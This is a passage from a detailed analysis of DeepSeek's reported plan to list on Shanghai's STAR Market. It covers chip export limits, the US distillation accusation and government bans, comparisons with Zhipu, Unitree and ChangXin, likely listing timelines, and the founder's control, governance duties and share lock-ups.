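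The June round gave DeepSeek's shares a price, and the second round raised it by about 42%, so the options can now be valued. But employees still cannot sell on an exchange. Liang reportedly hopes to spend some IPO proceeds on better incentives, though the chance to sell may matter more to employees who already hold options. That chance is also a risk for DeepSeek, because people who have stayed for their options may leave once they can sell.

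### US limits on chips

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Renting servers abroad has been one way for Chinese companies to use chips they cannot import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

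DeepSeek rents some of its servers, but it has not disclosed where they are or which chips they contain. If many of the servers are abroad, the rule could interrupt DeepSeek's training or force it to move work to China. The Ulanqab site would avoid this problem, but DeepSeek would still need chips for it. A prospectus would have to describe DeepSeek's dependence on suppliers, and the exchange would probably ask what would happen if they stopped delivering.

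Liang wants to address the shortage by using more Chinese chips. He told investors in September that increasing their share in model training was an important task, Jiang reported. Huawei could start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Liang also said that in internal tests the smaller models ran well on graphics chips made for video games and could handle most everyday tasks. Using gaming chips to serve customers would free better chips for training. But most of DeepSeek's computing power goes to training, and gaming chips do not solve the shortage there.

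### The accusation of distillation

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

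Beijing has dismissed the claims, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Reuters reported in November that, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique.

The risk for investors is that DeepSeek could face lawsuits or new sanctions, or lose a source of training data that its competitors still have. The STAR Market's guideline for AI companies requires them to follow data and intellectual property rules, so CITIC, if it is the sponsor, would have to ask how DeepSeek obtained its training data. A false answer in a prospectus would have much more serious consequences than DeepSeek's current silence.

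### Government bans and exports

On 19 October the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they already use. The order also covers DeepSeek's affiliates and products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's models. It does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as the Korea Times noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

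The department said that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China would "resolutely safeguard" the rights of its companies and opposed stretching the idea of national security too far. She also objected to politicising technology and trade, an objection that could also apply to the chip limits. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

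The order is dated 24 July, almost three months before it became public. DeepSeek was negotiating its second round for most of that time. It is not known whether the company or its investors knew about the order.

The direct loss of sales is probably small, since anyone can run DeepSeek's downloadable models without paying it. The ban on other companies' products that use DeepSeek could cost it more. A software firm that sells to both the US government and private customers may prefer to avoid DeepSeek altogether rather than maintain two versions. The damage depends on how much of DeepSeek's API revenue comes from American companies, and the leaked figures do not include this.

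China itself could also limit DeepSeek's foreign sales. In mid-October Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, ABC News reported. If the final rules covered DeepSeek's best models, the company might need permission to sell access to them abroad or to publish them for anyone to download.

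## What the listings of comparable Chinese companies show

The robot maker Unitree and the memory chip maker ChangXin (CXMT) listed on the STAR Market in the summer of 2026. If DeepSeek took as long as they did after registering for tutoring on 7 December 2026, its shares would start trading between early August and mid-September 2027. But neither company mainly develops large language models, unlike Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu's shares rose to more than 25 times their offer price and then lost almost 90% of their value.

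### Zhipu's attempt to list in Shanghai

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, first tried to list on the STAR Market, where DeepSeek now reportedly wants to list. It filed for pre-listing tutoring in April 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). The CSRC gave no feedback on its proposal, and by mid-December Zhipu had turned to Hong Kong, where its shares began trading on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu, called the listing the first IPO of a large-model developer anywhere.

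Zhipu's eight-month wait is the closest precedent for DeepSeek's plan, and it shows that a company can start tutoring and still never apply in Shanghai. DeepSeek has one advantage over Zhipu, which filed 14 months before the exchange published its conditions for AI companies. That removes the obstacle if the problem was a lack of clear conditions, but DeepSeek could face the same difficulty if the regulator was worried about a company with heavy losses.

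Zhipu's revenue rose 325% to 190.9 million yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, which drew on the prospectus. Its net loss over the same period was about 2.36 billion yuan, or more than 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue. DeepSeek's leaked figures for January to July 2026 show a loss of about 1.5 yuan per yuan of revenue. Part of the gap may come from accounting. Zhipu's costs included 1.15 billion yuan in computing fees, as Caixin Global reported, while DeepSeek had probably not yet recorded most of its infrastructure spending in its accounts.

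Zhipu sold about 37.4 million shares, or 8.5% of the company, at HK$116.20 each in its IPO. It raised about HK$4.35 billion and planned to spend roughly 70% of the net proceeds on model research. The offer price valued the company at HK$51.16 billion, the South China Morning Post reported. That was about 120 times its annualised revenue from the first half of 2025, at 0.9 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar. Hong Kong investors had therefore already accepted a higher ratio than that of DeepSeek's second-round valuation, which is about 90 times the annualised revenue reported in September.

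### Zhipu's share price

Zhipu's first day of trading in Hong Kong was fairly calm, with its shares rising a little over 13% to HK$131.50, according to *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (Wang, 2026). Five months later, its market value passed HK$1 trillion, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Coco Feng, 22 June 2026). Zhipu's new model had just come second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a ranking for front-end web development.

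JRJ put Zhipu's highest share price at HK$2,980, without giving a date. The figure is plausible. Zhipu had about 446 million shares before it issued more in July, so a value of HK$1 trillion required a price of at least HK$2,240. At HK$2,980, the company would have been worth about HK$1.33 trillion.

Zhipu's share price fell by 10% to HK$323.60 on the morning of 20 November, National Business Daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). The previous close was therefore about HK$360. The shares rose by just over 2% on 4 December, according to Eastmoney's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026).

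The 89% fall was a real loss, not the effect of a share split, which lowers the share price without reducing the value of anyone's holding. Zhipu's monthly return to the exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists about 488 million shares at the end of November, only about 5% more than after the July share sale. Someone who bought at the offer price and held on still had shares worth 2.8 times what they paid.

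At HK$323.60 a share, Zhipu was worth about HK$158 billion, or roughly 135 billion yuan. When DeepSeek began its second round in mid-July at 500 billion yuan before the new money, Zhipu had recently been worth about 700 billion. DeepSeek closed the round at the same price, and its valuation of 605 billion yuan is now about four and a half times Zhipu's. DeepSeek may deserve the higher valuation, but IPO investors can now compare it with a much cheaper listed rival and could well refuse to pay the second-round price.

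MiniMax, which listed after Zhipu, shows how much a single model release can move such shares. Its shares rose more than 40% on 4 December before closing up more than 17%, after it released M4, an open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to National Business Daily's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%，MiniMax涨超17%* (2026). Hong Kong's main index fell 1.17% that day. Anyone who bought MiniMax near the top had lost about 16% by the close.

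### What Zhipu raised after its IPO

Zhipu raised much less money in its IPO than in its later deals. On 9 July, the day after the six-month ban on sales by its original shareholders ended, it announced a sale of new shares to selected investors at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the last closing price. The deal was complete by 13 July, according to TMTPost, and raised about HK$31.4 billion, a figure that Linklaters confirms. That was about seven times what the IPO raised, for only 4.25% of the company. Zhipu planned to spend 55% of the money on research, 15% on expanding its business, and the rest on repaying short-term debt and on daily operations. By 20 November the buyers had lost about 80% on paper.

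Zhipu has also borrowed 20.14 billion yuan through convertible bonds that pay no interest and fall due in 2027. The holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, according to the monthly return, but have no reason to while the shares trade near HK$324. Unless the price nearly triples, Zhipu will probably have to repay the money in cash or borrow again.

A listing gave Zhipu quick access to capital, but DeepSeek would not get quite the same benefit in Shanghai, where another share sale usually requires another exchange review. DeepSeek also needs that access less, because the 105.5 billion yuan it raised privately in its second round is more than twice what Zhipu raised from the July sale and the bonds together.

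Moonshot AI's founder Yang Zhilin made a similar argument in an internal letter on 31 December 2025, calling private markets more efficient for AI start-ups. Moonshot's private valuation then rose from US$4.3 billion to more than US$20 billion by May. The company later applied to list in Hong Kong, so plentiful private funding doesn't seem to stop companies from seeking a listing for long.

Zhipu is a poor guide to founder control at DeepSeek. TMTPost put the fortune of Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, at US$11.6 billion in July, about a tenth of the company's market value at the time. Even if his entire fortune was in Zhipu shares, his economic stake was far smaller than Liang's two-thirds of DeepSeek.

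### How quickly Unitree and ChangXin listed

The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it on 1 June, 73 days later. The CSRC's registration took effect on 2 July, according to *DeepSeek、腾讯，获宇树科技战略配售* (The Paper 澎湃新闻, 2026). Trading began on 19 August, 152 days after acceptance.

ChangXin went through the later stages at about the same time. Its committee hearing was due on 27 May, and Eastmoney's *长鑫科技科创板IPO注册生效* (2026) reported on 12 June that its registration had taken effect. Its first trading day was 27 July, according to National Business Daily's *长鑫科技：将于7月27日（下周一）科创板上市* (2026).

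| | Unitree | ChangXin |
|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | 1 June 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Registration in effect | 2 July | 12 June |
| First trading day | 19 August | 27 July |
| From hearing to registration | 31 days | 16 days |
| From registration to trading | 48 days | 45 days |
| From hearing to trading | 79 days | 61 days |

The regulator moved quickly in both cases. For ChangXin, the exchange and the CSRC together took little more than two weeks after the hearing. The share sale took longer than the usual few weeks.

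The Paper called Unitree a model case for the exchange's confidential review of draft applications. The 152 days therefore exclude the exchange's earlier review of Unitree's draft. A company that skipped the confidential review would probably face more questions after its formal application.

### The same pace applied to DeepSeek

If CITIC registered DeepSeek's tutoring on 7 December 2026, the exchange could accept its application between 22 March and 13 April 2027, judging by the official time limits. The shortest interval at each later stage, taking the faster of the two companies where both dates exist, adds up to:

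- 73 + 16 + 45 = 134 days

The longer figure, 152 days, is based on Unitree's pace. The resulting dates range from about 3 August 2027 (134 days after the earlier acceptance date) to about 12 September (152 days after the later one).

This range is narrower than the one based only on the official time limits, which runs from mid-July to early November. A mid-July listing leaves only about three weeks between registration and trading, while Unitree and ChangXin each needed more than six weeks. Mid-July therefore looks too early, unless the review goes faster than it did for Unitree.

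The Wall Street Journal's sources expected a listing early in 2027. Even at the fastest combined pace, for trading to start by the end of March, the exchange would have had to accept DeepSeek's application by about 17 November 2026, and would then have published the prospectus. On 19 November, Liu still said that DeepSeek planned to submit the prospectus.

The calculation is not a forecast, because it uses two companies that succeeded in a summer when the authorities were keen to list technology firms, and the time from acceptance to hearing comes from Unitree alone. If DeepSeek registered in December and then faced a delay like Zhipu's, it would still not have applied eight months later, in August 2027. In the fastest version of the calculation, its shares would already be trading that month.

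DeepSeek also differs from both companies in ways that could slow its listing. Unitree and ChangXin were profitable in 2025, and they sell robots and chips, so the exchange could judge their business from orders and factories. DeepSeek reportedly makes a loss and has changed its prices twice in two months. The exchange would also have to review its dealings with High-Flyer and the investors behind its holding partnerships.

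### Whether the market could absorb DeepSeek's IPO

ChangXin is the more useful comparison for size. Its offer price valued the whole company at about 579 billion yuan, close to DeepSeek's 605 billion. It sold new shares worth 57.919 billion yuan, not counting an option to sell up to 15% more, according to Cnfol 中金在线 in *长鑫科技登陆科创板 开启产业新征程* (2026).

| | Zhipu | Unitree | ChangXin | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
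| Exchange | Hong Kong | STAR Market | STAR Market | STAR Market, reportedly |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | 150.80 yuan | 8.66 yuan | – |
| Share of company sold | 8.5% | 10% | 10% | Undecided |
| Money raised | HK$4.35 billion | 6.1 billion yuan | 57.9 billion yuan | Undecided |
| Value of the whole company | HK$51 billion | 61 billion yuan | 579 billion yuan | 605 billion yuan, private |
| Latest result | Loss of 2.36 billion yuan, first half of 2025 | Profit of 0.28 billion yuan, 2025 | Profit of 1.9 billion yuan, 2025 | Loss of 0.72 billion yuan, January to July 2026 |

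The table's profit figures for Unitree and ChangXin are calculated from each company's published ratio of offer price to earnings. Before one-off items, Unitree's profit was higher, at more than 600 million yuan.

With its option fully used, ChangXin's offering would have reached 66.6 billion yuan, almost exactly what a 10% stake in DeepSeek would cost at the second-round value. Individual investors applied for about 244 times the ChangXin shares first set aside for them, according to the company's announcement of the results. An IPO of the size DeepSeek would need is therefore possible in Shanghai, at least when investors are optimistic.

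Unitree opened at 1,100 yuan on its first day of trading and closed at 845, up 460%, which gave it a market value of about 342 billion yuan, according to JRJ's *宇树科技上市首日收涨460%* (2026). That value was roughly 200 times its 2025 revenue of 1.7 billion yuan. A blog headline on Cnfol put ChangXin's first-day value at 3.6 trillion yuan, more than six times its value at the offer price.

These prices came from trading in a small part of each company. Only 6.73% of ChangXin's shares could be traded at first, because the original owners and many of the new investors had to wait between six months and three years to sell, according to its listing announcement. STAR Market shares also have no daily price limits in their first five trading days. Unitree's offering was tiny compared with demand: nearly 9.8 million accounts applied for shares. DeepSeek would have to find buyers for about 11 times as much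 stock by value as Unitree did.

A big first-day rise also has a drawback for the owners. Unitree sold a 10% stake for 6.1 billion yuan, and by the close those shares were worth about 34 billion yuan. With a higher offer price, Unitree could have raised the same money by selling fewer shares, and its founder, Wang Xingxing, would have kept a larger stake. Wang holds about 30%, including shares held through an employee incentive vehicle.

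Some of the buyers were Unitree's own staff, which may interest DeepSeek as it tries to keep its researchers. Through two investment plans, 171 employees bought about 1.8 million shares at the offer price. At the first day's close, their paper gains averaged about 7.3 million yuan, not far below the 10 million a year that Xiaomi reportedly pays Luo Fuli. They have to hold the shares for one or three years, so the plans also give them a reason to stay.

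### DeepSeek's shares in Unitree and ChangXin

DeepSeek bought shares in Unitree through a strategic placement, the part of an offering reserved for investors who agree to hold their shares for a set time. Unitree set aside 20% of its offering for these investors, Beijing News reported. DeepSeek paid 141 million yuan for 2.31% of the offering, or about 0.23% of the company.

The rules allow several kinds of strategic investor, including large insurers, state funds and companies with business ties to the issuer. DeepSeek qualified through its business ties to Unitree. Unitree said in its announcement that working with a leading large-model company could help robots understand complex scenes, according to JRJ's *DeepSeek参与宇树科技上市配售，金额约1.41亿元* (2026). Tencent, which qualified in the same category, bought almost as many shares as DeepSeek.

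At the end of Unitree's first day of trading, DeepSeek had a paper gain of about 648 million yuan, more than its reported revenue from January to July. DeepSeek cannot sell the shares until August 2029, but depending on how it classifies them, the gain could still raise its 2026 profit. A reader of a future prospectus would then need to separate the gain from the AI business's results. JRJ put the combined gain of DeepSeek, High-Flyer and Jiuzhang Asset, another of Liang's firms, at more than 1.1 billion yuan.

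The evidence for the ChangXin stake is weaker. Zhitong Finance reported that DeepSeek had put about 175 million yuan into ChangXin's offering "through its funds". It used the same wording for Unitree, although Unitree's announcement names DeepSeek's own operating company. The buyer of the ChangXin shares could therefore be DeepSeek or a related investment vehicle. At the offer price, 175 million yuan bought about 20 million shares, or 0.03% of ChangXin.

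Both purchases have ordinary business explanations. AI servers need a lot of memory, and TMTPost reported in July that memory prices were still rising sharply. The purchases are weak evidence that DeepSeek was preparing its own IPO. A strategic investor needs money and a suitable relationship with the issuer, and many are already listed, as Tencent is, or have no plans to list.

The stakes are also weak evidence about DeepSeek's choice of adviser, because the two companies used different sponsors. CITIC Securities sponsored Unitree's listing, while CICC and CSC Financial sponsored ChangXin's.

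## How a listing would change ownership and governance

Liang would keep firm control of DeepSeek after an IPO. If the company sold 10% of its shares to the public, as Unitree and ChangXin did, he would still direct about 90% of the votes. The rules for listed companies would affect DeepSeek's governance more than the shift in votes would. For example, DeepSeek would have to publish results four times a year, and Liang could no longer vote on its largest deals with High-Flyer.

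### A hypothetical 10% offering

Nobody has reported how many shares DeepSeek wants to sell, so this hypothetical example assumes that it creates new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company and that no existing owner buys or sells. Each existing owner's percentage would then shrink by a tenth. The starting percentages come from the November company register and the estimate of Liang's economic share that IT Home reported.

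- Liang's economic share: 67.42% × 0.9 = about 60.7%
- Votes under Liang's control: 99.6075% × 0.9 = about 89.6%

The last column of the table adds a second step, in which Hangzhou Chengli and Hangzhou Chengyan transfer their DeepSeek shares to the investors, who then vote those shares themselves.

| Share of DeepSeek (%) | November 2026 | After the IPO | After the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang directly | 25.6 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
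| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Chengli and Chengyan | 24.3 | 21.9 | – |
| Their investors directly | – | – | 21.9 |
| National AI fund | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New shareholders | – | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| **Votes under Liang's control** | **99.6** | **89.6** | **67.8** |
| **Liang's economic share** | **67.4** | **60.7** | **60.7** |

Liang would lose more than twice as many votes in the handover as in the IPO, but he would lose no money, because the investors already own the economic value of those shares. He would keep just over the two-thirds of votes he needs for the most important decisions. Another sale of new shares, equal to about 1.6% of the company, would take him below that threshold.

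In practice, Liang could pass such a decision with less than two-thirds of all shares, because the test counts only the votes represented at a meeting and many small shareholders never take part. Even if the owners of Cheng'en also took their shares directly, leaving him with 60.7%, he could still pass it alone unless more than 91% of all shares were represented.

Liang would also have some control over the timing. His company Chengce manages both partnerships. Unless their agreements provide otherwise, it can decide whether to hand over the shares, keep them, or sell them and pay out the cash. If it sold them, the buyers would get the votes.

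A 10% offering would only just meet the minimum public float of 10%. After listing, the exchange excludes from the float any shares held by an owner of 10% or more, by anyone acting with that owner, or by directors and senior managers. At most companies, shares held by other early investors count towards the minimum. Liang controls nearly all of DeepSeek's existing shares, so only the national AI fund's 0.35% would count in addition to the shares sold in the offering. If senior managers bought more than 0.35% of the company in the offering, the float would fall below 10%. DeepSeek may therefore need to sell slightly more than 10%.

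Zimubang 字母榜, a Chinese technology commentary account, argued in July that Liang's large stake is bad for a listing, because companies that invested billions received no votes. But the listing rules don't cap a controller's stake, and they favour clear and stable control. The objection makes more sense as a point about price, because public investors may pay less for shares that give them little influence.

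### Weighted voting rights

Liang could protect his control of DeepSeek by giving his shares extra votes. To list, a company with weighted voting rights needs an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion yuan with annual revenue of 500 million yuan, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Offering Requirements*. DeepSeek would easily meet the 10 billion yuan threshold.

The STAR Market listing rules also require the holder of such shares to be a director who has contributed greatly to the company, or a vehicle that such a person controls. Each of these shares can carry at most ten votes, and ordinary shares must keep at least 10% of the total votes. In the hypothetical example, the 10% minimum would limit Liang's and Cheng'en's shares to four votes each, which would still give Liang about 89% of the votes after the handover.

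DeepSeek would have to decide whether to adopt weighted voting before its IPO, since a listed company cannot introduce it later. The extra votes would help Liang elect ordinary directors and issue new shares. But each share has only one vote when shareholders change the articles of association, choose independent directors or the auditor, or approve a merger. Without the extra votes, Liang would have 67.8% of the vote on a merger.

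The legal scholars Li Dongfang 李东方 and Li Gengkun 李耕坤 argued in *公司上市中的差异表决权规则及法律完善* (2023) that Chinese exchanges restrict weighted voting too tightly. They proposed making it easier for companies to qualify, with more detailed disclosure and better protection for ordinary shareholders. Few companies have used weighted voting. Only ten of the STAR Market's 611 companies had special share structures by July 2026, according to the China Securities Journal.

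### The board and shareholders' meetings

DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* reports that outside investors other than the national AI fund received no board seats in the June round. After a listing, at least a third of the directors would have to be independent, with no significant ties to Liang or the company, and one of these independent directors would have to be an accounting expert.

The board would also need an audit committee with a majority of independent directors. This committee takes over the work of the supervisory board, a separate body that used to oversee directors, according to the Shanghai exchange's notes on its 2025 rule changes 上海证券交易所 (2025). Under one listed company's articles of association, printed in the China Securities Journal in April 2025, a majority of the committee must approve the accounts, the choice of auditor, and the appointment or dismissal of the finance chief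 before the full board can consider them. If DeepSeek had the same articles, Liang could not dismiss Yan Wentao without the committee's consent.

The weakness of this arrangement is that Liang would choose most of the people meant to supervise him. Chinese rules try to limit this with cumulative voting, which a listed company must use when one holder and its allies own 30% or more. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder can give them all to one candidate. To be sure of a seat, a group needs more than this fraction of the shares:

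- 1 ÷ (number of seats + 1)

If DeepSeek had nine directors, three would be independent, one would represent employees and five would be other directors. Shareholders would elect the independents separately from the other five, and staff would choose the employee representative. Outsiders would need more than 25% of the shares to be sure of electing one independent director and more than 16.7% to be sure of electing one of the other five. With about 10.4% after the IPO, they could not be sure of a seat in either group. With 32.2% after the handover, they could elect one director in each group if they all agreed on the candidates.

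Holders of 10% can also demand an extraordinary shareholders' meeting, as shown in the meeting rules of the vaccine maker GDK 金迪克 (2025). Right after the IPO, almost every public shareholder would have to sign the request. After the handover, DeepSeek's five largest outside investors (Tencent, CATL, Monolith, China Mobile and CITIC) would together hold about 10.3%.

### Regular reports and sudden news

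DeepSeek would have to publish an annual report within four months of the end of the year, a half-year report within two months of the end of June, and first- and third-quarter results within a month of the end of each quarter. If it were still unprofitable, the exchange would put it in the STAR Market's growth tier for loss-making companies, and DeepSeek would have to explain its losses and their effect on research and staff.

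Between reports, a listed company must announce events that could move its share price. In April 2026 the chip designer Anlogic 安路科技 announced that Bian Lijian, one of its core technical staff, had resigned. It said he was bound by confidentiality and non-compete agreements and had handed over his work, and that there was no patent dispute. DeepSeek would have to make similar announcements about anyone it named as core technical staff. Outsiders had to learn from the press that Luo Fuli and Guo Daya had left DeepSeek.

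DeepSeek would also have to check and clarify rumours that might affect its share price, so it could no longer ignore every question from reporters. It would need a board secretary to organise this work. When the exchange tightened its conduct rules in April 2026, it made the secretary responsible for reporting problems with internal controls, according to its notes on the revision (上海证券交易所, 2026).

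MiniMax's shares jumped after it released M4, which shows that a new model can move its developer's share price. After a listing, DeepSeek's staff could therefore have information before a launch that would be valuable to a trader. DeepSeek would have to keep a list of the staff who had this information, and they could not trade on it. The Shanghai Stock Exchange allows STAR companies to publish important news outside trading hours, according to its *Targeted Continuous Supervision System*.

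This is a particular problem for Liang because High-Flyer trades Chinese shares. Its main funds try to beat stock indexes, and DeepSeek might well join one of them. Directors and shareholders with more than 5% must give the company any profit they make from buying and selling its shares within six months. High-Flyer would probably have to keep DeepSeek out of its funds, and would need strict barriers to stop advance news of DeepSeek's launches from influencing its trades in competitors' shares.

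The rules allow a company to delay or omit commercially sensitive information and require it to leave out state secrets. DeepSeek would therefore not have to publish its training methods, and any work it does for the government could remain undisclosed.

### Deals with High-Flyer and with shareholders

Liang controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, so listed-company rules would treat business between them as related-party dealings. DeepSeek would have to disclose any such deal worth more than 3 million yuan and 0.1% of its total assets or market value. It would also need a shareholder vote on deals worth more than 30 million yuan and 1% of that measure.

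If DeepSeek had total assets of about 150 billion yuan, roughly what it reportedly raised in 2026, those limits would be 150 million and 1.5 billion yuan. High-Flyer invested about 1 billion yuan in its Firefly II cluster, so selling the cluster to DeepSeek at that price would require disclosure but not a shareholder vote. Deals with High-Flyer within 12 months count together, so DeepSeek could not easily avoid a vote by splitting a large purchase.

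Liang and the partnerships he controls would have to abstain from a vote on such a deal. The new shareholders and the national AI fund, which would together own only 10.4% of DeepSeek, would decide the outcome. This is the public's strongest power in the hypothetical example, and Liang's majority could not override it.

Independent directors would still check smaller deals. Under another listed company's articles, which the China Securities Journal printed in August 2025, a related-party deal that requires disclosure can go to the board only after a majority of the independent directors approve it. The April version of the conduct guidelines from the Shanghai Stock Exchange 上海证券交易所 (2026) also prohibits controllers from using a listed company's money for themselves.

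These safeguards would mostly not apply to shareholders that are also customers or suppliers. A shareholder normally becomes a related party only if it owns at least 5%, and after the IPO Tencent would own about 3.6% of DeepSeek and CATL about 2.5%. Yet some of the internet companies in the second round plan to do business with DeepSeek, according to Yang. Liu pointed out that the investors include telecom operators with corporate customers and phone makers that control what runs on their devices.

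DeepSeek could therefore give Tencent a discount without asking the independent directors first. Public shareholders might learn of the discount only if the contract were large enough to require an announcement. Before the IPO, though, the exchange could ask whether DeepSeek sells to its investors at market prices.

### When the owners could sell

The table shows the earliest dates on which different owners could sell if DeepSeek applied in spring 2027 and trading began that August.

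| Owner | Earliest sale |
|---|---|
| Liang and Cheng'en | August 2030, or January 2031 if DeepSeek is still unprofitable |
| Chengli and Chengyan | Probably the same, because Liang controls them |
| National AI fund | July 2029 for its first shares |
| Core technical staff who own shares before the IPO | August 2028, or January 2031 if DeepSeek is still unprofitable |
| Most public buyers | The first day of trading |

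If DeepSeek had made no profit by 2031, Liang could sell at most 2% of the company that year and another 2% in 2032. The rule for recent shareholders would restrict Chengyan only until November 2029, but the rule for controllers would probably stop it from selling until at least August 2030.

The June investors may have agreed to hold their shares beyond the legal lock-ups. DoNews and Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) both reported a five-year lock-up, though Huxiu noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms. If the five years began in June 2026, these investors could sell from June 2031. Private agreements like this can extend the legal lock-ups but not shorten them.

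Large owners face further limits after the lock-ups end. *新国九条后减持规则概述*, by the law firm Han Kun (2024), says the CSRC tightened the rules for controllers and holders of more than 5%. Liang could not sell on the exchange if the share price had recently been below the IPO price. This would matter a great deal if DeepSeek's shares fell as Zhipu's did. His group could normally sell at most 3% of the company in 90 days through ordinary and block trades. At that rate, Chengli and Chengyan would need almost two years to sell all their shares.

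Early STAR Market investors can also sell more quickly to institutions that bid for their shares. The exchange's 2025 guidelines allow these transfers only for pre-IPO shares whose lock-up has ended.

### Staff shares

A listing would make employees' options much easier to value, but employees could not immediately turn them into cash more easily. Under CSRC guidance, a company can keep an option plan in place through its IPO if the plan covers no more than about 15% of the shares before listing. Employees cannot exercise their options during the review, and if they exercise them after the listing, they must hold the shares for three years.

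An employee who exercised options in August 2027 could therefore not sell until August 2030. The wait reduces the risk that researchers will leave as soon as DeepSeek lists, but it makes an IPO less useful for competing with rivals that pay cash now. Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) reported that offers to leading researchers had reached tens of millions of yuan, and in some cases more than 100 million.

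New awards after the listing could be more attractive. STAR companies can set aside up to 20% of their share capital for staff, twice the limit on Shanghai's main board, and have more freedom to grant shares at a discount. If DeepSeek created new shares for these awards, it would dilute all owners. An award equal to 5% of the enlarged company would cut Liang's economic share in the example from 60.7% to about 57.6%.

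### What Liang reportedly told investors in 2026

Liang reportedly told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Ben Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, attributed this to one unnamed source.

A fuller account comes from an unconfirmed transcript, circulated in July, of a four-hour investor meeting. Lin Sinan of the Hangzhou newspaper City Express summarised the transcript in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (2026). Lin placed the meeting during the second funding round, while Huxiu's July article placed it around the end of the first. It may be the same meeting as the one in May.

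According to Lin, Liang said that DeepSeek's only goal was artificial general intelligence and that products were a by-product. He did not want to build a super-app or compete for business customers, and compared today's revenue to sesame seeds and the later reward to a watermelon. He said DeepSeek had "always been commercialising", though this was not its goal.

According to the transcript, Liang also said his rule for pricing was that a reasonable profit recovers the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months. If those servers last five years, they earn six times what they cost, which is a high gross margin of about 83% before electricity and other running costs. The leaked API margin for January to July was almost the same, at 82.9%, which makes both leaks more believable.

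Liang said DeepSeek would keep releasing its strongest models openly and use the same models itself, according to Penghui Li (2026), in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*. Coding agents were a priority, unlike video and 3D generation, because they could improve both its products and its research. Lin reported that Liang thought open releases gave staff a sense of achievement and won goodwill. Liang also called them the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, which leaves open what he would do if it became much larger.

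### Pressure for revenue

Liu argued that DeepSeek must now deal with investors' commercial expectations, and public shareholders would add to them. Huxiu's June article described a conflict between these expectations and DeepSeek's open releases. Many companies run DeepSeek's free models themselves instead of paying for the API, but DeepSeek needs fast revenue growth to justify its valuation.

Shareholders could not force a change by voting. The listing rules don't require rapid growth or prohibit a company from giving its models away. A company listed on the STAR Market risks delisting if it makes a loss and its annual revenue is below 100 million yuan, but DeepSeek's revenue was reportedly several times that in seven months.

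Ben Jiang described Liang's large investment in the June round as a way to keep directing DeepSeek after outsiders invested, and the ownership figures support that. Even after the handover, Liang's share of the votes would fall below half only if DeepSeek issued new shares equal to more than a quarter of the enlarged company, and he could block such an issue himself.

Huxiu's July article gave a less confident assessment. In its worst case, competitors catch up, losses continue and Liang's control becomes nominal. He could lose real control without a hostile vote if DeepSeek needed money and investors refused to provide it on his terms. A low share price would also make staff awards less valuable. The large private rounds give DeepSeek some protection, since it could probably go a year or two after an IPO without raising more money.

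An IPO would limit Liang's freedom to change how DeepSeek spends the money it raises. The prospectus must state what the money is for, and DeepSeek would need a shareholder vote to use it for something substantially different. Liang could win that vote, but only after explaining the change in public. If the prospectus named research as the main use, this rule would help protect research funding.

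Fundraising has not visibly changed how DeepSeek presents itself. Kong Yuexin 孔月昕 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, found that DeepSeek's official WeChat account had posted only about models, open releases and technical reports since April. This is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would present itself after a listing, because it would then also have quarterly results to discuss.

### The state as shareholder and regulator

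Tide News reported in November that state-backed investors took a much larger part in the second round than in the first. If Liu's figure of 27% for the round is right, state investors would own roughly 4.4% of DeepSeek after a 10% IPO. Nearly all of that stake would carry no votes until the handover.

The IPO could give the state more votes. Unitree's strategic investors included the national social security fund, China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom, according to JRJ. If DeepSeek also reserved 20% of its offering for such investors, they could buy up to 2% of the company, in shares with ordinary voting rights. That is more than five times the AI fund's stake but far smaller than Liang's.

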